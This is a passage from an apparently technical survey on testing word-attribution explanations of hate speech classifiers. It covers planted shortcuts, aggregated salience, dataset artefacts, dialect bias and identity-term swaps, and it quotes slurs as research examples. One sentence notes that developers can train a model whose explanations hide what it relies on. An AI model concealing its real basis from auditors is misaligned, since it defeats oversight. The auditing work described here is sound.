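Agreement between several indirect checks cannot replace such an experiment. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) examined a method for finding the attention mechanisms responsible for social bias in language models. In one model, the method's scores correlated at −0.95 with scores for response length, and four further checks also suggested that the method was measuring length. Alam then asked directly for long or short answers. Among the short answers, length explained only 1% of the variation in the scores, so the explanation that all the earlier checks had supported was wrong.

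For a hate speech classifier, a reasonable routine is:

1. Write down the claim as a prediction, for example "without 'women', this post would no longer be labeled hateful". Specify the label, the threshold and what replaces the word.
2. Calculate comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the highlight, and for several random sets with the same number of words. Following Nguyen's rule, change only the words that could receive a score, and measure the same output that the scores explain.
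3. Repeat the test with another kind of replacement, preferably natural refills, and read some of the altered posts. If the result depends on the replacement, report both versions.
4. If you can train a copy of the classifier, plant a shortcut in its data and check that the scoring method finds it. Use a pair of words as well as a single one.
5. Rerun any method that involves random sampling, and try a method of a different type. Where they disagree about an important word, test that word directly.
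6. Write new posts that use the word in harmless and hateful ways, and run the classifier on them.

Testing an explanation method on a planted shortcut matters most when the method finds no other shortcuts, because a method that misses a known shortcut could also miss unknown ones. Developers can also train a model whose explanations hide what it relies on, so auditors have good reason to run the classifier themselves.

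Passing these checks is evidence about how outputs change with inputs, for example that replacing "women" in this post usually lowers the probability below the threshold, but it doesn't show how the classifier calculates that probability. Classifier B might raise the probability in direct response to the word "women", or it might first detect that a post is about gender and then treat the topic as a sign of hate. If these two versions gave the same output for every text, no test that only changes the words could distinguish them. A developer who wanted to repair B by changing its internal calculations would have to examine those calculations directly.

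## Listing the words a classifier relies on across many posts

One highlighted post can't show a developer whether a classifier generally penalises the word "gay". Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, warn that a few unrepresentative examples can suggest rules that the classifier doesn't follow. The usual remedy is to score the words of every post in a test set, combine the scores for each word, and rank the words by the result. Which words rank highest depends heavily on how the developer combines the scores.

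### Totals and averages

Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, study the problem with a scoring method called Anchor. It marks a word as an anchor of a post if the classifier's label almost always survives random changes to the other words. Let A⁺ be the number of times a word is an anchor in posts that the classifier labels hateful, and A⁻ the number of times it occurs in those posts without being one. Two common rankings are

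total = √A⁺

average = A⁺ / (A⁺ + A⁻)

The table applies them to invented counts for three words.

| Word | Occurrences | Times an anchor | Total | Average | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 10,000 | 100 | 10.0 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| a slur | 60 | 54 | 7.3 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| a misspelt name | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The total puts "the" first, because a word that common collects many anchors by mistake. The average puts the misspelt name first on the evidence of a single post. The last column uses the formula that Mor and colleagues propose instead:

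corrected share = (1/α) × (word's share of all anchors) − (1/α − 1) × (word's share of all non-anchors)

Here α is the assumed probability that an anchor is genuine. The table uses α = 0.5 and a vocabulary of only the three words. The slur now ranks first.

A cruder solution is to leave out rare words, but that also removes the unusual spellings people use to get slurs past a filter. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) keeps rare words in the ranking but lowers their scores.

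Scoring every word of every post can also be slow. Mor and colleagues needed almost two days to run the published Anchor program on 10,000 documents. Better code cut this to a little over an hour, and their shortcuts made the calculation up to 30 times faster with little loss of quality.

In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked words by their influence on Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and an open classifier called TweetHate. They used a variant of occlusion on 1,000 texts and left out of the ranking any word that appeared fewer than 20 times. "Gay" ranked first for all three classifiers, and "lesbian", "whites", "asians", "weak", "confused" and "lack" were in the top 15 for each.

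Shen and colleagues see the overlap as a sign that the classifiers interpret text in similar ways. The lists also overlap because all three come from the same texts, which language models wrote in response to prompts about 34 identity groups, so group names were bound to be common. "Pacific" is fourth on the list for OpenAI's service and "islanders" is ninth on the list for Perspective, presumably because both words come from the phrase "Pacific Islanders". The lists also don't show whether the classifiers flag harmless mentions of gay people. Nearly half of the dataset is hateful, and in a hateful text even a good classifier should respond to the word that names the target.

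### Words with opposite effects in different contexts

Suppose the word "gay" raises the probability that a classifier labels a post hateful by 0.40 in 50 posts and lowers it by 0.40 in 50 others. Its average score is zero, the same as for a word the classifier ignores. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.40 but doesn't show whether the word raised or lowered the probability. A developer therefore needs to see how the scores are spread and what the posts with the highest and lowest scores have in common.

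Ebert and colleagues group posts instead of averaging scores. They describe each post by its five highest-scoring words and use standard software to group similar descriptions. To test the method, they trained BERT on film reviews with a planted shortcut made of two invented words. One of the groups contained all 227 reviews with the shortcut and no others.

They then examined the 487 comments containing "gay" in a test set of Wikipedia comments. The classifier gave "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people" a 0.85 probability of being toxic. But they also found groups of non-toxic comments in which words such as "homosexual" and "LGBT" scored highly alongside "gay". A single average for "gay" would have mixed these comments with the rest. The scores are L2 norms of gradients, which have no sign, so someone still has to read many of the comments to judge whether a word raised or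 lowered the predicted toxicity.

### Cindy Wang's study of one network

Cindy Wang (2018) examined a single classifier in three ways, using the 24,802 tweets of the Davidson dataset, few of which are labeled "hate". The classifier is a neural network whose design had outperformed earlier classifiers on six of seven public hate speech datasets. Its final layer, after the convolutional and recurrent layers, has 100 units and keeps each unit's strongest response anywhere in the tweet. The network calculates the three class probabilities from those 100 numbers.

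Her first method was occlusion. She replaced each word in turn with a token for unknown words and displayed the results as heatmaps, which showed four kinds of error:

- In many long tweets, especially ones wrongly labelled offensive, the decision depended on only one or two words.
- In others, mostly long or hateful tweets, no word made much difference.
- Some decisions depended on stretches of text that make little sense as a unit, such as one that crossed a sentence boundary.
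- The network often confused "hate" with "offensive", as in the tweet where it reacted to "those god damn" and not to the slur.

Wang suggests that the convolutional layer spreads the signal of important words too thinly in the second case. The heatmap alone can't confirm this, because occlusion would also produce a flat heatmap if a tweet contained several hostile words, each enough to keep the label. The paper is also inconsistent about what the heatmaps show, as the text refers to the probability of the true class and the caption to the probability of the predicted class. For a misclassified tweet, the same word can raise one of these probabilities and lower the other.

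For her second method, she ran the whole dataset through the network and looked at the eight tweets that produced the strongest response in each unit of the final layer. One unit responded to "you" followed by a noun phrase, another to repeated symbols, a third to sports and a fourth to tweets in Dutch. Sports and Dutch have little to do with hatred, but the dataset's creators had searched Twitter for terms that included "yankee", which brought in baseball, and "hoe", which is also the Dutch word for "how".

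These units show what the network can detect, but not how much each one affects the label. Many had no clear meaning. Several detected "b\*tch", but none clearly separated sexist uses from casual ones. Rarer, ambiguous slurs such as "cracker" did not appear in any unit's top tweets.

A newer method trains a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break a classifier's internal activity into many more features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) split the 768 numbers that a BERT news classifier computes for each token into 6,144 features, with eight active per token. Their tool ranks the features by how often the classifier is wrong on texts that activate them, so a developer doesn't have to inspect all 6,144. Five doctoral students who tried the tool generally liked it, but some features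 had no clear meaning, and the students could not always reproduce a feature's behaviour with their own test sentences.

### "They call you" plus a word

In her third method, Wang put every word in the dataset into the template "they call you ___" and kept the words for which the network labelled the sentence hate speech. The template works with both nouns and adjectives, and she considered it more neutral than "you are ___". After she removed words that appeared in only one distinct tweet or contained non-alphabetical characters, 101 words remained.

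The list includes well-known slurs, as well as "blacks" and "jews", which speakers often use with contempt as nouns. It also includes dialect spellings such as "des" (these) and "boutta" (about to), which Wang takes as evidence of bias against certain ways of writing. She attributes the six hashtags on the list mainly to conservative users, but that does not fit all of them well, since one refers to Barack Obama's motto and another is the anti-police slogan "acab". Other words, including "waffle", "lactose" and "aeropostale", seem unrelated to hatred.

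She measured the list's quality by comparing it with Hatebase, a crowdsourced lexicon of hate speech. The last column gives the average result for random words.

| | Found by the template | Share found | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase terms | 13 of 182 | 7.14% | 1.05% |
| Their plurals | 13 of 91 | 14.29% | 1.06% |
| Both | 26 of 273 | 9.52% | 1.04% |
| Tweets containing a term | 1,453 of 24,234 | 6.00% | 1.21% |

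The template did about nine times better than chance but missed more than 90% of the Hatebase lexicon. About three quarters of the words it returned are not in Hatebase. Its better result on plurals may reflect the definition of hate speech as an attack on a group. The terms it found cover only 6% of the tweets with Hatebase terms, because it missed the most common ones, such as "b\*tch", which people often use casually. The comparison is somewhat circular, since the dataset's creators used Hatebase to find the tweets.

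A template test roughly measures whether a word is sufficient for the label "hate" in one context, so it also misses words that matter only in combination or that raise the probability of "hate" without changing the label. Rare words are a problem here too because, with a minimum of two tweets per word, a word like "waffle" may have appeared so rarely in training that the network's response to it is close to arbitrary.

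The wording of the template matters as well. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, tested a RoBERTa toxicity classifier with five published templates and 43 rewordings, for instance replacing "is" with "can be described as". They measured how unevenly the classifier treats identity terms by adding up the differences between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate:

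unevenness = Σ |FPR − FPRᵢ|

The result was 7.69 with the original templates and 5.78 with the rewordings. The same measure for missed toxic sentences rose from 1.22 to 2.77. Someone using only the original templates would therefore have overestimated the first problem and underestimated the second.

This weakness may be smaller in current language models. When *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) reworded prompts asking two commercial models to rate places, neither model's bias depended on the original wording. But when one rewording reversed the rating scale, GPT-6 Luna refused to rate intelligence in 61% of cases instead of 10%. Using several templates and reporting the results for each seems a sensible precaution and takes little extra computation.

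### Tracing mistakes back to the training posts

Developers often care most about the words behind a classifier's mistakes, so they may rank words using only the posts it got wrong. Pezeshkpour and colleagues did this in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, with a BERT classifier trained on 5,000 of the Davidson tweets. They left out words from a hate speech lexicon, and the highest-ranked features in the misclassified tweets were ".", "you", "@", "the", ":" and "&".

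Such a list is hard to interpret by itself. These features occur in so many tweets that they might rank just as high in the ones the classifier got right. The list also can't include a word that affected the classifier during training but doesn't appear in the misclassified tweets.

The researchers therefore traced the mistakes back to the training data. An influence function estimates how a prediction would change if one training post had counted slightly more. By itself this produces a list of influential posts, and when they read those posts they saw nothing that explained the errors. So they added a second step, which they call training-feature attribution:

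1. Take a post that the classifier got wrong.
2. Estimate the influence I of each training post on that prediction, and select the posts with the highest and lowest values.
3. Calculate the gradient of I with respect to the words of each selected post. This shows which of its words gave it that influence.
4. Take the top word from each post and count how often each word comes up.

For example, if the classifier wrongly flags "yo! that's sick", one influential training post might be "shut up!". Highlighting the "!" in that training post shows what the two posts share.

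On the Davidson data, the most frequent words were "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". "You" and "@" had also appeared in the simpler ranking, while "white" and "trash" were new.

To check both lists, the researchers replaced each feature with a mask token in the tweets that contained it and counted how often the predicted label changed. Masking "white" changed 33.3% of predictions, compared with 13.6% for "you", 12.7% for "the", 12.5% for "is", 10.5% for "@", 7.6% for "!" and 5.0% for "trash". Masking a random token changed 1.8%.

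This is better evidence than either list because it doesn't depend on the gradient methods that performed badly in the planted-shortcut tests by Bastings and colleagues. The result for "white" is strong. The smaller results are less certain because "@" or "the" can occur several times in a tweet, and masking every occurrence would change the text more than masking one random token. The percentages also don't show how many tweets changed from toxic to harmless and how many changed the other way. "Trash" may have scored low because "white" or another insult kept the label the same.

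Pezeshkpour and colleagues also asked nine graduate students to find shortcuts planted in film reviews. The students identified 47.0% of them with training-feature attribution, 31.6% with Integrated Gradients and 3.7% with influential training examples alone. The study was small, and the students saw only reviews that the classifier had misclassified in errors involving the shortcut. In practice, users must first collect test posts on which shortcuts cause errors, which the researchers consider the biggest limitation of training-feature attribution.

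Influence estimates may be unreliable, at least for large language models. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that they were worse at identifying relevant training examples than a search for examples with similar internal representations. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers changed the training data. Even when the estimates work, they may not explain much. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the estimates identified examples that made models behave worse, but the researchers could not work out what those examples had in common.

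### From a list to a finding

A word near the top of a list is a good candidate for a direct test. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this step. A language model suggests patterns that might predict a label and writes each as a short piece of code. A statistical test then discards the patterns that don't predict the label. Another language model edits texts to remove a pattern while keeping their meaning, and the researchers measure how far the classifier's probability falls.

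They tried this on CivilComments, a large collection of comments labelled for toxicity. For BERT, removing frequent use of "you" lowered the probability of "toxic" by 39.7 percentage points, removing religious terms by 43.0, and removing insults such as "idiot" by 66.8. These figures are upper limits on each pattern's effect, because one edit could remove several patterns. Six of the ten patterns they tested contained names of identity groups. A simple list of the ten words most strongly associated with toxicity contained only insults, so a developer who relied on that list alone would have missed every identity group.

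Removing a word can also have little effect on a classifier even when the word is strongly associated with a label. In film reviews, words like "superb" and "terrible" predicted the label well, but removing them lowered BERT's probability by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier doesn't use these words. However, the edits had to preserve the review's opinion, so the remaining or substituted words may have given BERT the same information.

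People can also easily misread the listed words. *An Explainable DistilBERT-BiLSTM-Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection* (2026) reports that LIME identified "yall" and "hoes" as the main reasons for a hate label, and describes both as strongly offensive or derogatory. "Y'all" is an ordinary plural of "you" in the American South and in African American English. The researchers took its influence on the label as a sign that the classifier was working well, though it could have alerted them to a dialect bias.

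Ranking words by weight does not separate those that should count from those that should not. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, had people sort words with large weights in word-count models into genuine and spurious signs of the label. They judged 73 words genuine and 40 spurious for toxic Wikipedia comments, and 45 genuine and 72 spurious for toxic tweets. A larger weight did not reliably indicate a genuine sign. In film reviews, for example, the name of the actor Steven Seagal had a larger weight than the word "failure".

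## Telling a dataset artefact from a sign of hatefulness

Suppose a classifier labels "Anyone watching the #football tonight?" hateful, and "#football" has the highest word score. The developer can tell that something has gone wrong only because everyone knows football isn't hateful. If the highest-scoring word were "Muslims" or a slur, the score would be harder to interpret, because the classifier might have learned a sign of hatefulness or only a pattern specific to its training data.

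*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* formally defines a dataset artefact by comparing two data sources. D is the source of the training posts, including how people collected and labelled them. D* is an ideal source, in which expert annotators label a fair sample of the posts the classifier will be used on. A feature is a dataset artefact if it correlates with the label in D but not in D*. Sampling from D* is usually too expensive, so developers have to rely on indirect evidence about it.

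### Why a word score cannot settle the question

A scoring method uses a classifier, a post and a replacement for missing words. It does not use a definition of hate speech or any information about how people collected the training posts.

Suppose users of one forum write "football" as a code word for an ethnic group, to get past the moderators. On another forum, researchers happen to collect posts during a week when football fans are abusing a female commentator. Classifiers trained on the two collections could give the same output for every post. Their word scores for "football" would then be identical, even though the word is a sign of hatefulness on the first forum and an artefact of when the posts were collected on the second.

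High accuracy on held-out posts doesn't show whether a word is a dataset artefact or a sign of hatefulness either. Developers usually take those posts from the same collection as the training posts, so an artefact predicts the label in both.

### How artefacts get into a dataset

Abusive posts are rare, so researchers search where they expect to find them. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined how this affected six datasets. Their main example is a widely used collection of 16,165 tweets that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy published in 2016. Waseem and Hovy had searched Twitter for words likely to appear alongside abuse. The search returned many tweets about whether women should commentate on football, and a lot of them were sexist.

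The words most strongly associated with abuse in the Waseem data were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". In the Founta data, which also come from Twitter but are closer to a random sample, the top ten words were all swear words, slurs or insults. Search terms used to collect the Waseem data also predicted the label: "WomenAgainstFeminism" was associated with abusive tweets and "gamergate" with harmless ones. In another dataset, "CBS" and "Hollywood" were among the best predictors because many posts repeated the antisemitic claim that Jews control the American media.

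A few prolific authors can have a similar effect. Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets in the Waseem data, and a single account wrote 99% of the racist ones. A classifier can do well on such data by learning one person's favourite topics and phrases.

Avoiding keyword searches when collecting posts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) chose four English datasets of posts sampled more or less randomly or by community. Each platform still had its own predictive words. On the white supremacist forum Stormfront, these words mostly concerned race, while on Gab they more often concerned religion. On Twitter, they included "RT", which marks a retweet, and the placeholder for a username.

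Identity terms can become artefacts because people use them so often in abuse. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a convolutional network trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test sample were toxic, so Bayes' rule gives the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic:

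0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

To find out whether this imbalance caused the errors, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms to the training data. For a control group of networks, they added 4,620 random passages instead. They tested all the networks on 77,000 template sentences and added up how far the false positive rate for each of 51 identity terms differed from the overall rate. The total was 74.13 for the original networks, 77.72 for the control group and 52.94 for the networks with the balanced data, while overall quality hardly changed.

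A single network could not score above 51 on this measure, so the totals presumably cover all ten training runs. That would make the average difference per term about 0.15 before balancing and 0.10 after. The experiment is good evidence that the imbalance was one cause of the bias, but more than two thirds of the unevenness remained, so either the network needed more balancing data or the bias also had other causes.

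The remaining source of artefacts is the annotators. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, estimated how likely each tweet in two datasets was to be in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not unique to them. In the Davidson data, this probability correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42. A classifier trained on those data wrongly labelled as offensive 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English.

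However, the same classifier wrongly gave the label "hate" to only 0.8% of the tweets in African American English, compared with 3.8% of those in white-aligned English. In the Davidson data, then, the association with dialect is mainly an artefact of the label "offensive", and it affects a hate speech classifier most when developers merge the two labels. In the Founta data, African American English also had a weak positive correlation (0.14) with the label "hateful".

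The dialect estimate depends on the words in the tweet, and some words typical of the dialect, such as "ass", are also ones that annotators tend to find offensive. This guarantees some correlation between dialect and offensiveness labels. Sap and colleagues therefore also ran their classifiers on tweets by people who had stated their race. Tweets by African American users were 1.5 times as likely as those by white users to be labelled offensive. This difference is smaller, but it doesn't depend on the dialect estimate.

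An experiment with new annotators traced part of the bias to the labelling instructions. In 42.5% of their ratings, annotators who saw only the text judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone. The figure was 33.1% in a second group, whose instructions mentioned the dialect, and 30.1% in a third, whose instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. But the tweets were the same in every condition, so the labels depended partly on what the annotators knew about the author.

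### Newer datasets and models

Artefacts still seem to affect classifiers trained on a single dataset. Girón and colleagues fine-tuned models on HateXplain and tested them on four other datasets. BERT's AUC fell from 0.866 on HateXplain to an average of 0.688 on the other four. Mistral 24B, a much larger language model, fell from 0.924 to 0.658, and it scored 0.524 on HateCheck, barely better than guessing. The same model had scored 0.877 on HateCheck when prompted without fine-tuning.

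Fine-tuning clearly did harm in that case, but artefacts may not be the only reason. The datasets define hate speech differently, and some training runs may have failed, since one encoder scored 0.149 on HateXplain itself, far worse than guessing. The scores of most other language models fell much less than Mistral's.

The dialect penalty also persists in models that people still use. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a popular open toxicity classifier, and found that it scored text in African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than text in standard American English, and 8.8 times higher for "identity hate". *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found a related bias in reward models, which developers use to train chatbots towards answers that people prefer. These models matched human preferences 4% less well on average for texts in the dialect,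 and often scored the mainstream version of a text higher. Reward models aren't hate speech classifiers, but they are one way a dialect penalty could enter a language model that was never trained on the Davidson data.

### Four kinds of predictive word

Ramponi and Tonelli call every word that strongly predicts the hateful label a lexical artefact, and then ask whether it is authentic or spurious. An authentic artefact can convey hatefulness or profanity, or often appears in hateful contexts. A spurious one is a word that nobody would expect to predict hate speech. Their "spurious" category is therefore the one that corresponds to a dataset artefact as defined above. They also separate words about minority groups from all other words, which gives four kinds:

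| | About a minority group | Other words |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | Slurs, including reclaimed ones | "hate", "kill", "stupid", swear words |
| Spurious | "muslim", "women", "jews", "gay" | "people", "country", "kids", "RT" |

To find the words, Ramponi and Tonelli used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word occurs in hateful posts with how often it occurs in all posts:

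PMI = log₂ [ P(word in a hateful post) / P(word in any post) ]

PMI can be calculated in the same way from the figures that Dixon and colleagues give for toxic comments. "Gay" is in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments, so its PMI is log₂(3 / 0.5) = 2.6. "Black" is in 0.7% of toxic comments and 0.6% of all comments, which gives a PMI of 0.2. Ramponi and Tonelli rescaled the scores and averaged them over the four platforms, which moved words typical of only one platform, such as "RT", down the list. Two annotators with a background in linguistics then sorted the top 200 tokens. They agreed well, and their agreement improved after they discussed their differences.

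The category for identity terms is the most debatable. Hate speech has to attack a group, so hateful posts will name groups more often than other posts, even in a perfectly fair sample. The word "muslim" is therefore not purely an artefact under the formal definition, which uses an ideal source D*. *Competency Problems*, by contrast, would treat even "kill" as spurious, on the grounds that no single word should decide the label. The table gives a useful first guess about a word, but it can't replace examining how a particular classifier uses that word.

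### A procedure for judging a salient word

1. **Measure the association.** Calculate how much more often the word occurs in hateful training posts than in all of them. Count the distinct authors as well as the posts. If there is no association, the classifier's response to the word probably comes from its earlier training or from other words in the post.
2. **Check how people gathered the data.** Look for the search terms, the dates, the platform, the number of posts per author, and what the annotators knew about the writers.
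3. **Swap the word.** Replace it with a comparable word that does not have the same history in the dataset, and leave the rest of the post alone.
4. **Test on data collected another way.** Find new posts that contain the word, have people label them, and compare those labels with the classifier's.
5. **Consult the definition.** Decide whether the word is evidence of hate speech by itself, only in combination with something else, or not at all.

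Outsiders who audit a commercial service usually have to start at step 3. Ramponi and Tonelli propose that dataset publishers include an "artifacts statement" listing the most predictive words for each label, the label's definition and the method of calculation. That would give outsiders much of what they need for the first two steps.

Step 4 provides the best evidence about the classifier's errors because it counts them on real posts. The last step is still necessary, because the first four show how a word behaves in the data and in the classifier, but not how it should affect the classification, which a person has to decide.

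### A football hashtag

For a classifier trained on the Waseem data, the first two steps give reason to suspect that "#football" is a dataset artefact. "Football" has the third strongest association with abuse in the dataset because of the search terms used to collect the data and the few prolific authors in it.

A swap can confirm that the classifier reacts to the topic, but the choice of replacement matters. "#Sport" would be a poor choice, because "sport" is also among the ten most predictive words and the output might not change. "#Gardening" would be better if it isn't common in the abusive tweets.

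Wiegand and colleagues carried out the fourth step. They collected 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport and ran a classifier trained on the Waseem data on them. It labelled 70% of the tweets abusive. The researchers read the tweets and found that at most 5% were, so more than nine in ten of the abusive labels were wrong.

They also measured how much such words had inflated the classifier's score. Its F1, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed posts and false alarms, was 80.5 on the Waseem data. Removing 25 topic words from the dataset lowered this to 74.7, and removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3. When they tested the original classifier on the five other datasets, its F1 was between 53.0 and 61.7. By contrast, classifiers trained on the Founta data and on a large set of Wikipedia comments scored about 85 on each other's data.

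The fifth step is easy here because no definition of hate speech mentions football. "#Football" is therefore an artefact, and a faithful explanation that highlights it reveals a fault in the classifier.

### An identity term

"Muslims" is different because the fifth step gives a mixed result. Girón and colleagues wrote a checklist for language models that starts with whether a text targets a protected group, so "Muslims" could have a high word score in a hateful post even if the classifier is good.

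The sampling of the training data distorts how much weight the word appears to deserve in a harmless post. Suppose that an identity term occurs in 5% of hateful posts and 0.1% of harmless ones. If 0.29% of all posts are hateful, the average rate that Tonneau and colleagues found on Twitter, then 13% of the posts containing the term are hateful. In a dataset where 35% of posts are hateful, about the proportion of abusive tweets in the Waseem data, 96% of the posts containing the term are hateful. The term is equally common in hateful posts in both cases, but training on the dataset rewards a classifier for treating it as almost sufficient evidence of hatefulness.

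Swapping one identity word for another tests for a dataset artefact most clearly when the sentence is harmless. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, report that toxicity classifiers labelled "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" non-toxic. Neither sentence is hostile, so the difference can only come from an association with the identity word.

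Wenchang Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran identity swaps on four current language models that classify hate speech from a prompt. They used the 421 HateCheck templates that exist in identical form for all seven groups, 325 of them hateful and 96 harmless. For each group g they calculated

excess error = average over templates of (error for g − mean error for the other six groups)

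The differences between groups largely disappeared on the harmless templates. These models no longer seem to make the mistake that Dixon and colleagues described, at least on short, simple sentences. But HateCheck has been public for years, so the models may have seen it in training.

On the hateful templates, the models made the opposite mistake. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. For example, Hy4 labelled "Women are just so sickening" harmless but labelled the same sentence hateful when it named any other group. A developer who looked only for identity terms with excessively high word scores would miss this fault, because here the term "women" contributes too little.

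Removing identity terms provides further evidence that they are partly informative. Ramponi and Tonelli replaced the spurious identity terms in the training data with a single special token, so that BERT could not learn anything about a particular group. When they trained it on Twitter and tested it on Stormfront, the false positive rate on posts that mentioned these terms fell from 40% to 12%, but F1 also fell, from 67.7 to 63.1. If the terms had been pure artefacts of the Twitter data, hiding them should not have made the classifier worse on another platform. F1 fell in most of their other comparisons too, though often by less.

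### A slur

A slur easily passes the first and last steps, because it is usually strongly associated with the hateful label and Girón and colleagues' checklist has a question about slurs. But the checklist also has a question about whether the writer endorses the hostile message or is quoting, joking or criticising it, and a word score doesn't show this.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, illustrate the problem with two sentences from HateCheck. "That's only natural for a queer like you" is an attack, and "We fought hard for queer rights" is not. The systems in the original HateCheck study did much worse on reclaimed slurs than on harmless swearing, and Sabadin and colleagues suggest this is because their training data contained plenty of harmless swearing but few slurs used in solidarity. Part of a slur's weight would then be an artefact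 of what the dataset left out. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by adding such examples.

Step 2 matters a great deal for slurs because annotators often see only the text. Sap and colleagues found that Perspective gave "Wussup, n\*gga!" a toxicity score of 90% and "What's up, bro!" a score of 7%. Many speakers of African American English would say the two greetings mean the same thing. But an annotator who knows nothing about the writer may well label the first one offensive, and the classifier then learns from that label as if it were correct.

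The swap also has to be different for slurs. Replacing a slur with a neutral name for the same group makes a hateful post less hateful, so a good classifier's output should fall. In a clearly friendly post, the same replacement should leave the output unchanged, and a large fall shows that the classifier relies on the slur regardless of how the writer uses it.

Current models have not solved this. Wenchang Wang and Song traced most of the apparent differences in false positives between groups to reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. Someone comparing the raw error rates could easily conclude that the models penalise any mention of those groups. Sabadin and colleagues tested how well five open systems, from a keyword list to two recent moderation models, could separate harmful texts from similar-looking harmless ones in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of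 system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. Their test sets cover more than slurs, so the result concerns the wider problem of judging a text by its vocabulary.

A slur is usually good evidence of hatefulness, and a developer who removed it from the training data as if it were an artefact like "#football" would lose a useful signal. The doubtful cases are posts where the slur has a high score but nothing else is hostile.

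### If annotators disagree, who decides?

One could object that D* doesn't exist. If people disagree about what is hateful, the ideal sample has no correct labels, and calling a word an artefact only expresses a preference about what moderators should remove. Choosing expert annotators doesn't avoid the problem, because someone has to choose the experts. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which annotators with stronger racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less toxic and posts in African American English as more toxic.

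Even researchers who look for labelling mistakes can be too confident. Girón and colleagues call the "not hateful" label a clear error for the post "N\*ggas be dirty as shit in real life on my kidss". But in African American English, the first word can mean "people", "dirty" can mean treacherous, and "on my kids" is an oath. Read that way, the post is a complaint about people in general, and the label was right.

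The objection is correct about some words, but not every judgement is arbitrary. All the definitions that Girón and colleagues compare require hostility towards a protected group, and none of them could justify counting "#football" or "RT" as evidence. Some disagreement also comes from missing information. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, annotators who knew about the dialect were less likely to call the tweets offensive than annotators who saw only the text. This suggests that part of the difference was about what the tweets meant rather than what a platform should allow.

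The remaining question is one of policy, for instance which groups to protect. Once a platform has written its policy down, developers can check a classifier against it. Wenchang Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the models' instructions. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic but doesn't mention immigrants. One model then began to miss hateful statements about immigrants. That is a reasonable way to apply the definition, so anyone who wants those statements labelled hateful should change it. The models that had missed hateful statements about women continued to miss them, which is an error under the definition.

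## Comparing the highlighted words with people's reasons

Annotators can highlight the words that justify the label they give a post. Researchers call these words a human rationale and compare them with the words that a scoring method picks out as most influential for a classifier. This comparison measures plausibility but can't measure faithfulness, because the annotators know nothing about the classifier.

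### The highlights in HateXplain

HateXplain was the first hate speech dataset to include human rationales. Its 20,148 posts are 9,055 tweets and 11,093 posts from Gab, which Mathew and colleagues found by searching for words in lists of abusive terms. Three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and named the groups it targeted, such as women, Muslims or refugees. If most of them considered it hateful or offensive, two or three people highlighted the words that justified the label. Some of these people had not labelled the post themselves, so their highlights are guesses at someone else's reasons. Posts labelled normal have no highlights.

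On average, people highlighted about 5.5 of the 23.4 tokens in a post. The three most common content words in the highlights of hateful posts are two slurs and the spelling "moslems", and 30% of hateful posts contain at least one of them. A classifier that only looked up words in a list would therefore match many of these highlights without using the context.

### Measuring the overlap

Token F1 compares the two highlights word by word. Precision is the share of the classifier's highlighted words that people also highlighted, recall is the share of people's highlighted words that the classifier's highlight includes, and

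token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

IOU F1 compares unbroken stretches of text instead. The IOU (intersection over union) of two stretches is the number of words in both divided by the number of words in either. Two stretches match if their IOU is above 0.5, and the F1 is calculated from the matches.

Suppose people highlight "rats always find a way in" in the invented post about Muslim neighbours, and a scoring method highlights "rats", "find" and "innit". Precision is 2/3 and recall is 2/6, so token F1 is 0.44. But no single word highlighted by the method covers more than a sixth of the phrase, so IOU F1 is zero. A low IOU F1 may mean only that people highlight phrases while the scoring method picks separate words.

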